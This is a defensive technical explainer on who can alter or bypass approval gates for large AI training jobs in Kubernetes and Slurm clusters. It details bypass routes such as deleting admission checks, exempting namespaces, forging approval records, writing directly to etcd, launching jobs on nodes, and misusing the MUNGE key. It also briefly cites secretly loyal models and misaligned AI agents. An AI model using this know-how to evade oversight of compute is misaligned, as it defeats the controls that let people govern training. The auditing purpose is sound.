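# Who can change the job scheduler and its approval rules at an AI lab

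## What a scheduler enforces, and what it means to change it

A cluster scheduler is software that decides which jobs run on which machines of a computing cluster, and when. AI developers train large models on such clusters, where a single job may occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Two widely used schedulers are Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, and Slurm, an open-source scheduler that the company SchedMD develops for Linux clusters. Because large jobs normally start through the scheduler, it is a natural place for an approval gate, a rule that stops a large job from starting until named people have approved it.

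An approval gate is software that relies on settings, files and records, and somebody has the right to edit each of them. A researcher who can only submit jobs has to follow the gate's rule, but an engineer who can rewrite the rule, or the data it reads, follows it more or less by choice.

### From submission to start

Suppose a researcher submits a training job that requests 4,000 GPUs, the processors on which most AI training runs. On a Kubernetes cluster, the job arrives as a request at the API server. This is the front end of the control plane, the group of servers that accept requests, apply the rules and direct the cluster's other machines. According to Kubernetes' documentation, the request then goes through three stages. *Access Control*, a guide from Switch, the operator of the Swiss academic network, summarizes them as three questions: who are you, are you allowed to do this, and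 does this follow the rules?

Authentication identifies the user making the request, for instance from a certificate or a token. Authorization checks whether the cluster's permissions allow that user to perform the requested action on the object. Admission control, the last stage, checks a permitted request against further rules before Kubernetes stores it. Unlike authorization, it has access to the request's contents, so a rule at this stage can treat a 4,000-GPU job differently from a 4-GPU job.

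A request passes authorization if any one authorization module permits it, but it fails admission control if any one admission module rejects it. No other module can therefore overrule an approval rule at the admission stage. Permission to edit that rule may come from any of several authorization modules, so a count of the people who hold it has to cover all of those modules.

A request that passes goes into the state store, a single database that holds the cluster's jobs, the rules meant to restrict them, and the permissions that determine who may change those rules. In Kubernetes this database is etcd, the backing store for all cluster data according to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*.

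The job is now on record but has not started. A site that wants jobs to wait their turn can add Kueue, a queueing system that Kubernetes (2022) presented as an addition to the existing scheduler, kube-scheduler, rather than a replacement for it. Kueue keeps the job suspended, so none of the job's working parts exist on the cluster yet, as the cloud provider Verda explains in *Job queueing (Kueue)*. Kueue's *Admission* describes two phases of waiting. Kueue first tests whether the queue's quota, the amount of computing resources that its jobs may use together, covers the request, and if so reserves that amount. It then waits for the admission checks listed in the queue's settings. Kueue's *Admission Check* explains that each check can be pending, ready, due for a retry or rejected for a given job, and that the job goes ahead only when all of its checks are ready.

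Kueue's built-in checks cover spare capacity and the dispatch of jobs to other clusters, but not human approval. However, according to Kueue's *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller*, the program that decides whether a job passes a check can run outside Kueue, so a lab could write one that returns "ready" only after two named managers have signed off. Kueue also has a simpler hold, described in *Labels and Annotations*: a job can be created with a mark that keeps it from reserving quota. Users can remove the mark later but cannot add one. Because the mark is part of the job's own record, a lab that relied on it for approvals would have to prevent the researcher who submitted the job from removing it.

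Once every check is ready, kube-scheduler assigns the parts of the job to machines. On each machine, an agent called the kubelet makes sure the assigned parts run.

Slurm's process is shorter, and its control plane is mainly one program, slurmctld. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes the steps. A request goes first to the site's submit plugins and then through a check of the user's limits. Next, slurmctld evaluates the job's priority and either selects machines or leaves the job in the queue. When the job is due to start, slurmctld issues a digitally signed credential that identifies the resources for it, and slurmd, a program on the machines, verifies the signature and launches the tasks.

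The obvious place for an approval gate in Slurm is the submit plugin, typically a script written by the site. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, this script runs whenever a job is submitted or later modified, and it can reject the submission or the modification. A simple gate would reject the job, and the researcher would resubmit it once the approval existed. The script can also use systems outside Slurm (SchedMD, 2017), so the approvals could be kept in a separate register. Limits for users and accounts can come from Slurm's own state store, the accounting database behind the slurmdbd program.

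### Roles, administrators and records

A role is a named set of permissions that a person or a program can hold. For the purposes of an approval gate, an administrator is any person or program that can change the system's settings as well as its own jobs. Kueue separates batch administrators, who configure the queues, from batch users, who submit jobs to them. In Slurm, many commands of the main administrative tool work only for root, the unrestricted account on a Linux machine, according to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*. Kubernetes gives access to service accounts, which programs use, as well as to people. Giving a program administrator rights is safe only if the people who can direct it are trustworthy.

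Standing access is access that a person or program holds all the time. The alternative is access that an engineer requests for a particular task and loses afterwards. An audit log is a chronological record of who did what. Kubernetes' auditing covers the actions of users, applications and the control plane. A log deters nobody, though, unless someone other than the person whose actions it records reads it. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone, for example by having one engineer write a change to the gate and another put it into effect.

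### Four ways a gate can stop working

A gate can fail even when all the software works as intended. Someone can remove or weaken its rule, exempt a person from the rule, change the data the gate reads, or start a job on the machines without going through the gate. Each of these requires a different permission and leaves traces in a different place.

The most direct way to bypass approval is to change the rule. In Kueue, the queue's settings list its admission checks, so an engineer with permission to edit the queue can also remove the approval check, and later jobs then need only quota. Raising the threshold from 1,000 GPUs to 10,000 removes the check for every job between those sizes. Kubernetes treats such an edit like any other request, and the audit log can record it. In Slurm, the rule is a file that slurmctld tries to reload at each submission, so an edit applies from the next job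 submitted. If the file is broken or missing, a running slurmctld uses the last version that worked, so the rule still applies.

An exemption leaves the rule unchanged but stops it from applying to someone. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, separate areas for different teams or purposes, and an administrator can select which of them Kueue manages. According to Kueue's *Opt-in Namespace Management*, Kueue checks this selection first and does not manage any job in a namespace outside it, whatever labels the job carries. The default selection in Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* leaves out two namespaces, kube-system and kueue-system. Red Hat's *Managing jobs and workloads*, the manual for a commercial edition of Kueue, requires a label on each namespace that Kueue should cover and lists cluster administrator permissions as a prerequisite. If an engineer removed the namespace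 for hardware tests from the selection because short test jobs kept getting stuck in the queue, the approval rule would no longer apply to anyone submitting jobs in that namespace. The rule's text would stay the same, so an auditor who read only the rule would miss this exemption as well as the default ones.

Someone can also get around the gate by changing the data it uses. If a lab relies on a quota to keep large jobs waiting, an engineer can raise the quota a hundredfold, so that the check still runs but every job passes. Approval records can also be changed. Kueue stores the result of each check with the job, so a person or program with permission to write that result could enter "ready" without a manager's approval, and Kueue would act on the false record as designed. If approvals are kept in a separate ticket system, its administrators have as much power over the gate as the cluster's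 administrators, and they may work in a different department.

A job can also start without going through the gate. SchedMD compares slurmd to a remote shell, a program that waits for work, executes it and returns the result. The machines underneath are ordinary Linux computers, and an engineer with administrator rights on them can run a training program there directly, with no job in the queue. Kueue has a milder version of this gap because it may not manage jobs that lack a queue label. Its documentation describes several settings that close the gap, including one that suspends any unlabelled job in the namespaces it covers, but a site has to turn them on. When a job goes around the gate, the rule, the exemptions and the approval records stay unchanged, so a review of configuration changes would not detect it, but comparing the programs running on the machines with the list of approved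 jobs would.

### Insiders, and the ordinary need for broad rights

Approval gates mainly constrain people who already work at the lab, and the most serious threat they guard against comes from the same people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, identifies the leaders of AI projects as the largest danger of hidden tampering, because they could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to themselves. A senior employee could attempt it too. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count insiders among four groups that might corrupt a model, alongside nation-states, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations, and they call for access controls, tamper-proof logging and insider threat programs. A person with such a plan may also control the infrastructure. Forethought expects senior figures to have significant influence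 over how a project allocates its computing power, and wants security measures that hold against even the most senior insiders. The scenario depends on AI much more capable than that of April 2025, when Forethought thought it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. A gate on large jobs would also be a partial defence at best, because Forethought warns that any fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, could produce a model that acts against its specification, and a fine-tuning job may be small enough to stay under the threshold.

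Engineers also hold broad rights because they have to keep the cluster running. Machines break, and someone has to take them out of service and bring them back. Software needs upgrading, too. The Kubernetes project no longer actively maintains its documentation for version 1.36 and refers readers to a later version, and each cluster upgrade touches the same control plane that applies the rules. Outages are the strongest reason for broad rights, because the approval gate itself can cause them. If the submit script is invalid when slurmctld starts, slurmctld shuts down with a fatal error. Even a valid script blocks most other work in slurmctld while it runs, so a slow one can hold up the whole cluster. In Kueue, an entire queue becomes inactive if a single check is missing or its controlling program has not marked it active. An engineer responding to an outage needs the right to repair the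 gate, and in most designs that right also lets the engineer remove it.

### How many people, and who else sees

Every working cluster has powerful administrators, so having them proves little about a lab. The important questions are how many people can change the scheduler or its approval rules, and whether someone else must see a change before or after it takes effect.

The people who could switch the gate off without anyone else's help can be called the solo set. Its size depends on permissions, which include role assignments, accounts on the servers and the database, and the rights of any program that applies settings automatically. A list of the cluster's official administrators will usually understate the solo set, because it omits the people who run the ticket system and anyone who can log in to the machines as root.

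Whether a second person sees the change depends on procedure, which permission lists only partly show. The relevant evidence is a review that the software enforces, an alert that reaches a colleague, or a log that someone outside the team reads. If the software will not apply a change until a second engineer approves it, the first engineer is no longer in the solo set, at least by that route. If the review comes afterwards, the engineer stays in the set but is more likely to be discovered, though the job may already be running by then. Kueue does not evict a job it has already admitted when an administrator adds a check to the queue, unless the new check comes back as rejected or due for a retry. A reviewer who restored a missing approval check on Monday morning would therefore still have to find any jobs that had started over the weekend.

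## Administrator roles, admission rules and the etcd store in Kubernetes

An engineer who changes an approval gate in Kubernetes normally does so through the API server, which checks the engineer's permissions, applies the admission rules and can log the request. The same engineer may also have access to the files and database that the API server depends on, where Kubernetes applies none of these checks.

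### Permissions that only add up

Kubernetes usually manages permissions through role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists actions, such as creating or deleting, and the kinds of object they apply to. A binding gives the role to users, groups or service accounts, in one namespace or across the cluster.

According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions are purely additive and there are no deny rules. If one role allows an engineer to edit the queues, no other role can take that right away. To keep its platform team from changing the gate, a lab therefore has to write a role that lists the permissions the team needs and leaves that one out.

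A role with wildcards can cover every kind of object, including kinds that do not exist yet. An engineer who received such a role before the lab installed Kueue could edit Kueue's queues as soon as they were created. The built-in namespace roles, view, edit and admin, can also gain permissions over time, because Kubernetes adds to them the permissions of any cluster-wide role that carries a certain label. This lets add-ons extend the standard roles to new kinds of object. People can therefore gain rights without any change to their bindings, so a reviewer has to check what each role contains as well as who holds it.

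The admin role allows its holder to create roles and bindings in a namespace, but not to change the namespace itself or its resource quota. Holders of the edit role can run programs as any service account in the namespace and so use that account's permissions. If the program that records approvals runs in the same namespace as the researchers' jobs, a researcher with the edit role could use that program's permissions. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes boundaries within a namespace as weak and recommends separate namespaces for different levels of trust.

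The cluster-admin role is above these roles and allows any action on any object. Its holders can edit the queues, change anyone's permissions and delete any admission rule that Kubernetes stores as an object. By default, Kubernetes gives this role only to the system:masters group.

Membership of the system:masters group gives broader access than the role. Kubernetes' *Authorization* describes the group's access to the API server as unrestricted, because members bypass RBAC and any authorization webhook, an outside service that makes permission decisions for the API server. Removing bindings does not reduce a member's access because it is hard-coded into the API server, according to the security company Trend Micro's copy of the CIS Benchmark, a set of security recommendations from the Center for Internet Security. Where users log in with client certificates, membership can give them cluster-admin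 credentials that nobody can revoke. Some clusters create such a "break glass" certificate by default for emergencies.

The cluster's bindings do not show who belongs to the group either. Kubernetes takes a user's groups from the authentication step, so the people who issue certificates or run the login system decide who is a member. The Kubernetes documentation advises binding users to the cluster-admin role instead of adding them to the group. An administrator can later remove that binding.

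A lab can forbid an action outright by placing an authorization webhook before RBAC. Kubernetes checks its authorizers in a fixed order and stops at the first one that approves or denies the request. RBAC can only approve requests, but a webhook can also deny them. The webhook could refuse changes to the gate even from someone with cluster-admin, though not from a member of system:masters. Administrators of the control-plane servers can change the order of the authorizers by editing the API server's configuration.

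### Rights that lead to other rights

RBAC has a safeguard against users giving themselves more permissions. A user can create or change a role, or bind it to someone, only if the user already holds every permission in the role. The Kubernetes API enforces this even in clusters that do not use RBAC to authorize requests.

Three special permissions get around the safeguard, including escalate and bind. Escalate lets a user who can edit roles add permissions to them that the user does not have. Bind lets a user who can create bindings grant a role without holding its permissions, so a user who can bind the cluster-admin role can appoint administrators. A site can restrict bind to particular roles, as in a Kubernetes example where a user may grant only the admin, edit and view roles in one namespace. Software that sets up roles for others needs either escalate and bind or every permission it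 grants, so programs often hold these two permissions.

The impersonate permission lets one user act as another, with that user's rights. Kubernetes warns about it but recommends it for administrators who work from an account with few permissions and impersonate a more powerful user when necessary, which avoids accidental changes. A lab that follows this advice may have a short list of cluster-admin holders and a longer list of people who can act as one of them. The practice leaves a usable record because, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, an audit entry has separate fields for the user who logged in and the user they impersonated.

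Rights over credentials have much the same effect. A user who can both request and approve client certificates can create one in almost any name, including that of a system component, and a user who can issue tokens for service accounts can obtain those accounts' permissions. Kubernetes also recommends periodic reviews, because if an administrator deletes a user but not the user's bindings, a later account with the same name inherits the rights. A lab that searches only for "cluster-admin" will miss all of these when it counts the people who could change its gate.

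### Admission webhooks and CIS item 5.1.12

A lab can gate requests at the admission stage with an admission webhook, a service that receives requests from the API server before Kubernetes stores them. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes validating webhooks, which can reject a request, and mutating webhooks, which can also change its contents. The lab can instead write an admission policy, a rule in a small language called CEL that the API server evaluates itself. Kueue's admission checks run later, on jobs that Kubernetes has already stored. However, an edit to a Kueue queue is an ordinary request, so an admission webhook or policy can restrict it.

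Each webhook has a configuration object that determines which requests the API server sends to which service. Item 5.1.12 of the CIS Benchmark recommends removing access to these objects where possible. Tenable's *5.1.12 Minimize access to webhook configuration objects* explains that anyone who can create, modify or delete them can control webhooks that can read everything entering the cluster and, in the case of mutating webhooks, change what they receive.

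This right comes close to full control in practice, although it formally covers only two kinds of object. Secrets, in which Kubernetes keeps passwords and tokens, pass through admission, so a webhook could collect credentials that carry other rights. A mutating webhook could also change a job or a role binding after a trusted administrator submitted it and before Kubernetes stored it. If someone deletes the webhook configuration for an approval gate, the API server stops sending new jobs to the approval service for review, even though the service keeps running normally.

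Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, says its Nessus scanner does not test this item, so a lab that relied on the scan would have to check by hand who holds the right.

### Why stored rules cannot protect themselves

The Kubernetes API server does not run webhooks or stored policies on requests that change the admission configuration. An admission rule stored as an API object therefore cannot block the deletion of another such rule.

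Kubernetes exempts webhook configurations from admission webhooks to prevent a lockout. Without this exemption, a faulty webhook that rejected every change would also reject requests to repair or remove it, and no administrator could fix the problem through the API. Red Hat's description of the webhook objects likewise explains that webhooks could otherwise put a cluster into a state from which it could recover only by disabling the whole webhook mechanism. By default, version 1.37 also exempts six kinds of request that concern authentication and authorization, because a faulty webhook could otherwise cut the cluster off from its own permission checks.

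SIG API Machinery, the group of Kubernetes developers responsible for this part of the system, acknowledges that the exception lets a sufficiently privileged user delete critical policies without anything in the admission chain stopping them. A lab could still use a stored policy to block edits to Kueue's queues, since queues are not part of the admission configuration. But anyone able to delete the policy could then edit the queues, so for a person with cluster-admin the policy adds only one more step and one more log entry.

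*KEP-5793*, the Kubernetes design proposal that addresses this problem, calls it the self-protection gap and describes two other weaknesses of stored rules. The rules do not apply until someone has created them and the API server has loaded them, so a cluster that is new or being restored from a backup can accept requests for a time without them. The rules also depend on etcd and may not load correctly if it is unavailable or corrupted.

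The proposal also considers three alternatives. Deny rules in RBAC could protect the webhook configuration, but they would require a significant redesign of RBAC with far-reaching consequences for other components, and a new cluster would still start without its admission rules. A site could build its rules into the API server's code, but it would then have to maintain its own version of Kubernetes. It could also use outside tools to restore deleted rules from a repository, but they would do so only after a delay.

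### Rules on the control-plane servers

The project's solution is to keep some rules in files on the control-plane servers, outside the API. An earlier proposal from April 2020 covered only webhooks, and KEP-5793 added policies in January 2026. Version 1.36 included the feature in alpha, switched off by default. Version 1.37, released on 26 August 2026, moved it to beta (Kubernetes, 2026), and the project's list of feature gates shows it on by default. Sites can now use it without enabling it first, but a cluster with no rule files behaves as before. The release calendar lists version 1.38 for 16 December 2026. Before declaring the feature stable, the project wants feedback from at least two production users and stable use over at least two releases, so a lab that adopted it in autumn 2026 would be among the early users.

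The API server reads the files when it starts. If any file is invalid, the server does not start, which the developers consider safer than running without the expected rules. While running, it watches the files for changes and, by default, also checks them every minute in case it missed one. It tests a new version before applying it, then replaces the old rules in a single step. If the new version is faulty, the server keeps the old rules and logs an error. An engineer can therefore repair a bad rule by correcting the file, even if the rule blocks every request to the API. This removes the reason for the exception that leaves stored rules unprotected.

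Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains how such files can protect other rules. The API server applies file-based rules before stored ones, and it applies only file-based rules to changes to the admission configuration. The page's example policy blocks anyone from modifying or deleting a stored admission rule with a "protected" label. If the gate's webhook configuration had that label, a cluster administrator who tried to delete it would get an error. Even a member of system:masters would be blocked, because membership bypasses authorization but not admission control, which runs later.

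The example policy covers changes to existing rules but not the creation of new ones. Mutating webhooks run before validating ones, so a new mutating webhook could alter a job before it reached the gate. A lab would want its policy to cover new webhooks too. It could also protect Kueue's queues in the same way, or put the gate's own rule in a file.

Putting the gate itself on disk is harder. File-based rules have to work before etcd is available, so they cannot refer to anything in the cluster. A file-based policy can contain a fixed threshold and examine the job's own contents, but it cannot look up a list of approved jobs stored as a Kubernetes object. A file-based webhook can call an approval service, but only at a fixed web address and with credentials from outside the cluster. That service would usually run elsewhere, and its administrators could approve jobs themselves.

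The lab would also have to set its approval webhook either to reject requests or to let them through when the approval service fails. KEP-5793 recommends letting requests through while a site introduces a webhook and temporarily during troubleshooting. That is sensible for most webhooks, but an approval webhook left on this setting lets unapproved jobs start whenever the approval service is unavailable.

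Storing the rules on disk gives control of them to whoever can write to the control-plane servers. These people can edit the files and change the API server's configuration, including the setting that points to the files. At many sites, a configuration tool such as Ansible or Puppet copies the files to the servers, so anyone who can change what the tool delivers, for instance through a repository, has the same power. In a managed service, the cloud provider's staff may run the control plane.

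SIG API Machinery claims that platform teams can now guarantee that a cluster administrator cannot remove their baseline policies. This holds for requests to the API, but an administrator may be able to reach the policy files on disk another way. Kubernetes warns that users who can run privileged containers can use them to gain access to the underlying machine. If cluster administrators can start such containers on the control-plane servers, they can reach the policy files. A file-based policy can forbid privileged containers, and the feature's documentation includes an example that does this but exempts the kube-system namespace. A lab that copied the example would have to restrict who can run anything in that namespace.

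The way the files are supplied can also undo the protection. The Kubernetes project mentions ConfigMaps, which are API objects that hold settings, as one way to supply them. A person with permission to edit the ConfigMap through the API could change the rule without logging in to a server.

File-based rules are also harder to inspect. Users cannot list them through the API, so an auditor needs access to the servers or a trustworthy copy of the files. Each API server reads its own files, and Kubernetes does not synchronize them, so if the files differ, one server may accept a job that another would reject. Each server publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the rules it has loaded, and operators can compare these hashes to find a server whose rules differ from the others'.

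### What the audit log records

A change made through the API can leave a detailed record, but only if the lab has set up auditing. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server creates these records, and a policy file determines which requests it records and in how much detail. Without a policy file, it logs nothing. The server compares each request with the policy's rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If no rule matches, it doesn't record the request.

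The audit level determines how much of a change a reviewer can see. Suppose an engineer raises the gate's threshold from 1,000 GPUs to 10,000. At the Metadata level, the log entry gives the engineer's name, the time and the object, but not the new threshold. At the Request level, it also includes the submitted change, so the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct it. A lab would want at least the Request level for its queues, roles, bindings and admission configuration. Auditing increases the API server's memory use, which is a reason not to record everything in full.

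Entries also contain network addresses, but only the last is reliable because the client can invent the others. Admission rules can add notes to an entry, including the name of the rule that made a decision. The names of file-based rules have a reserved ending, so a reviewer can tell their decisions from those of stored rules.

The API server can write the audit log to a file on its own disk or send it to an outside service. A local file offers little protection against an administrator of the control-plane servers, who could alter both the log and the rules. Sending the log to a service run by different people solves this problem. The connection to that service can lose entries in its default mode when too many arrive at once. Kubernetes counts the entries lost to errors, and also has a strict mode in which a request fails if the API server cannot record its arrival.

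The audit policy is also a file on the control-plane servers, so an ordinary API request cannot change it. Editing a rule file is not an API request, so the audit log has no entry for it. However, the API server counts each reload, publishes the time of the latest one and updates the hash. The lab can tell from these figures that the rules changed and when, but not who changed them. To identify that person, it would need the servers' access records or the history of the repository that delivered the file.

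### Direct access to etcd and to the machines

Someone who can write directly to etcd, the cluster's state store, can change anything in it without going through the API server. The Kubernetes documentation lists direct access to etcd as a way around the cluster's security controls, because admission control does not apply to it and the Kubernetes audit log does not record it. Etcd holds the roles and bindings as well as the jobs, so a person with write access needs no role in the cluster to change them.

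Access to etcd normally depends on a client certificate, and any certificate from an authority that etcd trusts gives full access. Even certificates that exist only for health checks can typically read and write everything. Kubernetes does not use etcd's own permission system. *May 1 Security Release Patches RBAC Bypass in Transactions* (etcd, 2026) reports a fix for a flaw that let users bypass that system, and says Kubernetes control planes were unaffected because the API server does its own authentication and authorization.

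Anyone who can read the API server's private key for etcd, or issue a new certificate that etcd trusts, can gain cluster-admin rights by reading credentials or changing the access rules. They could also enter a false approval or a larger quota. File-based admission rules would remain in place because they are not stored in etcd, but the API server would not apply them to data written directly to the database. The Kubernetes audit log would not record the change, so any evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as network records or a comparison with a backup.

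Only the API server and any backup tools need access to etcd. The people who can use their etcd credentials include the administrators of the control-plane servers and the team that runs the backups, which a lab could easily leave off its list of cluster administrators.

People with access to the machines that run the jobs can also bypass admission control. The kubelet on each machine accepts some commands directly, and neither admission control nor the audit log covers them. It can also start programs from files on the machine's own disk, even if they fail the admission rules. For large training jobs, this access is more limited than access to etcd, because each machine gives control of only its own processors. A 4,000-GPU job needs 500 machines with eight GPUs each. However, many operations teams have one tool or credential that works on every machine, and anyone who holds it could start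 a large job this way.

### Documented mitigations

Most of the Kubernetes project's advice on roles is meant to limit the number of powerful accounts. Administrators should grant rights within a namespace where possible, avoid wildcards, use cluster-admin accounts only when a task requires them and keep people out of system:masters. They should also give few programs powerful service accounts and run those programs apart from less trusted ones. A site can enforce the security standards Kubernetes publishes for containers to stop ordinary users from running privileged containers.

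Kubernetes recommends a dedicated certificate authority for etcd, so that a certificate issued elsewhere in the company does not accidentally grant access to the database. It also advises protecting the private keys of etcd and the API server, and considering limiting network connections to etcd to specified addresses. These measures take little effort compared with what etcd access permits, and a lab could show an outside auditor that they are in place without revealing anything about its models.

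On each machine, operators should restrict root access, the kubelet's network port and the directories from which it starts programs. They should make the kubelet check who is calling it, because it allows anonymous access by default, although most Kubernetes providers change this. The Kubernetes project also warns against a broad permission that appears to be read-only but lets its holder run commands in every container on the machines it covers. Where the kubelet starts programs from local files, operators should log all access to those files centrally to provide some of the record that the audit log lacks.

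None of these measures requires a second person to approve a change. They take rights away from some people, so fewer can make a change alone, but those who keep the rights still can. In the table below, "yes" assumes an audit policy that covers the relevant objects. The holders listed are typical, since each lab divides the work differently.

| Right held | What it can change | Does the Kubernetes audit log record its use? | Who usually holds it |
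|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-admin role | Every object in the cluster, including queues, quotas, roles and stored admission rules | Yes | Platform engineers and some automation |
| Membership of system:masters | The same objects, with no authorization check that could refuse | Yes | The people who set up the cluster; holders of an emergency certificate |
| Escalate or bind | Permissions, up to cluster-admin unless restricted to certain roles | Yes | Access administrators and software that installs other software |
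| Impersonate | Whatever the impersonated user can change | Yes, with both identities | Administrators who work from accounts with few permissions |
| Approving certificates or issuing service-account tokens | Who can log in, and under which name | Yes | Access administrators and certificate software |
| Write access to webhook configuration | Which webhooks apply, and through mutating webhooks the contents of other people's requests | Yes for the configuration; changes inside the webhook's own service need a separate record | Platform and security engineers; installers of add-ons |
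| Write access to the control-plane servers | File-based rules, the audit policy and the API server's configuration | No; reload counts and hashes show that file-based rules changed | Server administrators, configuration tools, or the cloud provider |
| Client certificate for etcd | Everything in the state store | No | The API server and backup tools, and the people who can read their keys |
| Root access to the machines that run jobs | The programs on those machines | No | Hardware and operations engineers |

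## Administrators, configuration files and the accounting database in Slurm

Slurm's three main programs are slurmctld, which decides which jobs run; slurmd, which runs them on the machines; and slurmdbd, which manages the accounting database. The database holds Slurm's users, their limits and their administrative rights. An approval gate runs inside slurmctld but may rely on limits from the database, so a person with rights over either slurmctld or the database can weaken the gate.

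Slurm's accounting data is stored in a MySQL or MariaDB database. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that Slurm's commands connect through slurmdbd because users would need the database password if the commands connected directly. One slurmdbd can serve several clusters. For larger systems, SchedMD recommends putting the database on a separate machine, which may have its own administrators.

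### Who has special rights

Two of Slurm's privileged identities, root and SlurmUser, are accounts on the servers. Root on the slurmctld server can change the configuration, the submit script and the program itself. Slurm's central programs run as SlurmUser, which defaults to root for slurmdbd, although SchedMD recommends a different account. Slurm's list of administrators does not show who can log in as root or SlurmUser, so an auditor has to check the servers' login settings.

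The other three identities are levels of access that slurmdbd stores in the database. An Administrator can alter anything on slurmctld as if they were SlurmUser or root, without a login on the server. The level is set in the person's user record and applies to every slurmctld that the same slurmdbd serves. If a lab ran a test cluster and its main training cluster from one slurmdbd, an engineer made an Administrator to look after the test cluster would also control the training cluster.

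An Operator can add, change or remove any user, account or other object in the database, including the limits. Operators can also see data that the site hides from ordinary users and create reservations, which set machines aside for particular people for a time. An Operator's documented rights do not cover slurmctld's other settings.

An account coordinator manages one or more accounts, the database entries where Slurm records a team's or project's limits and usage. Coordinators can add users and sub-accounts, change limits, and cancel jobs or move them to another account. SchedMD's *User Permissions* recommends choosing a trusted person, and explains that a coordinator cannot raise a job limit above that of the parent account. The coordinator of a team's account therefore cannot exceed a 1,000-GPU limit set on the account above it, but could raise a limit set only on individual researchers.

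Sites can widen or narrow the coordinator role. ManKier's *sacctmgr*, a web copy of the manual for Slurm's account tool, describes a flag that makes every user of an account a coordinator of that account and all its sub-accounts. An auditor therefore has to check account flags as well as the list of named coordinators. ManKier's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for slurmdbd's settings, describes an option that stops coordinators from changing users, accounts and limits in the database.

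### Operators can appoint Operators

Operators can add other Operators without an Administrator's approval, and removing an Operator does not remove the people they appointed. A lab with three Operators on Monday could have ten by Friday, so a count of Operators is accurate only for the day it is made.

Kubernetes also lets people pass on permissions they hold, but only if they have a separate right to create bindings. A lab using Kubernetes can therefore let an engineer edit its queues without letting that engineer give the same right to others. Slurm combines the two rights in one privilege level, and SchedMD documents no weaker level that can edit limits across the cluster.

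An Operator's power over an approval gate depends on how the lab built the gate. If the gate is a limit in the database, every Operator can raise the limit and belongs to the solo set. If it is a submit script, an Operator has no documented right to edit the script but may still be able to change data that it reads, such as which account a researcher belongs to. To know its exposure, a lab should set up an alert for every change of access level, because an annual list would miss people who were Operators for only a few weeks.

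### Three places where enforcement depends on a setting

Slurm's configuration file, slurm.conf, determines which checks slurmctld performs, including whether it runs a submit script. The file also contains a setting, off by default, without which Slurm does not enforce the limits a site has entered, as SchedMD warns. An auditor could therefore find a 1,000-GPU limit in the database that Slurm does not enforce. Some limits have no effect even with the setting on. For example, according to ManKier, certain caps on total usage appear in the listing for the top of a cluster's account tree, but Slurm does not enforce them there.

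Every Slurm user must be able to read slurm.conf, because many Slurm commands need it. Any researcher can therefore check whether the lab enforces its limits, which is easier than inspecting the file-based admission rules in Kubernetes. The file's permissions on the server determine who can edit it. The file can also include other files, so anyone who can edit one of those can change the configuration too.

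According to SchedMD, an edit to slurm.conf normally takes effect when Slurm's programs restart or someone triggers a reload. This may happen days after the edit and be done by a different person. For example, an engineer who restarts slurmctld for an upgrade also applies any change a colleague made to the file the week before. To find out who weakened a rule, a reviewer needs the file's history. Slurm does not keep this history, but a version-controlled repository would.

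The accounting database holds the limits and access levels. When someone changes them through slurmdbd, it sends the change to the other programs, which don't need a restart. If slurmdbd fails, slurmctld keeps using its last copy of the limits, so an outage does not remove them.

Limits can also depend on a job's quality of service (QOS), a named class of jobs with its own priority and limits. A QOS can multiply an account's limits by a set factor. In SchedMD's example, an account limited to 30 processors can use 60 under a QOS with a factor of 2. A QOS can also let jobs exceed the maximum number of machines for a partition, a group of machines with common rules. An auditor who read only the account's own limit would therefore underestimate what its users can run.

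Administrators can load a whole set of limits from a file. In the newest version of the tool, one mode resets every limit that the file omits for an account it names, so an administrator who left out a line could remove a limit by accident. Restoring the limit may not stop jobs that started in the meantime, because one of Slurm's enforcement modes lets running jobs continue even if they exceed a new limit.

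The submit script is the third place, and editing it doesn't require a restart. Most people who can edit it are server administrators, who might not appear in Slurm's database.

| Place | What it controls | Who can write to it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| slurm.conf | Whether limits apply and whether a submit script runs | Root on the slurmctld server, the file's owner, and any tool that delivers the file | After a restart or reload |
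| slurmdbd.conf | Coordinators' database rights, how long transaction records last, and the database login | Root or SlurmUser on the slurmdbd server | After a restart or reload |
| Accounting database, through slurmdbd | Limits, QOS and access levels | Administrators and Operators; coordinators for their own accounts | Immediately |
| Submit script | Which jobs slurmctld accepts | Root on the slurmctld server and anyone else with write access to the file | At the next submission |

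### How Slurm identifies a user

All these levels require Slurm to identify who sent a request. By default, it does this with MUNGE, an authentication service whose security depends on a secret key. The machines in a cluster normally share that key, and in SchedMD's standard setup the slurmdbd server has it too.

SchedMD warned that, because most installations trust MUNGE, an attacker who used a flaw in it (CVE-2026-25506) to obtain the key would immediately undermine Slurm's security. It advised sites to treat the flaw as if it gave root access. The same reasoning applies to staff who can read the key in the course of their work, including anyone with root on a machine that holds it. Root on one machine in Kubernetes gives direct control of only that machine's processors, but in a Slurm cluster with a shared key it may amount to an Administrator's rights over the whole cluster. A hardware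 engineer who repairs machines could therefore belong to the solo set.

SchedMD suggests using separate keys for each cluster and for traffic between clusters, which would limit the damage if one key leaked. Slurm also has a built-in authentication method that this flaw did not affect, but a site cannot safely switch to it while jobs are running.

Slurm identifies users by numeric ID when they connect but stores their rights by username. The people who maintain the directory that links the two could therefore also affect which person Slurm treats as an Operator, and they often work in a general IT department.

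### What the transaction list proves

Slurmdbd adds an entry to its transaction list when someone uses it to change a user, account or limit. Each entry gives the time, the type of action, who made the change, the records affected and the details. A reviewer can search the list by person or by account. If an Operator raised a team's limit from 1,000 GPUs to 10,000, the list should show who did it and when. This record needs no separate setup, whereas Kubernetes keeps no such log until a site writes an audit policy.

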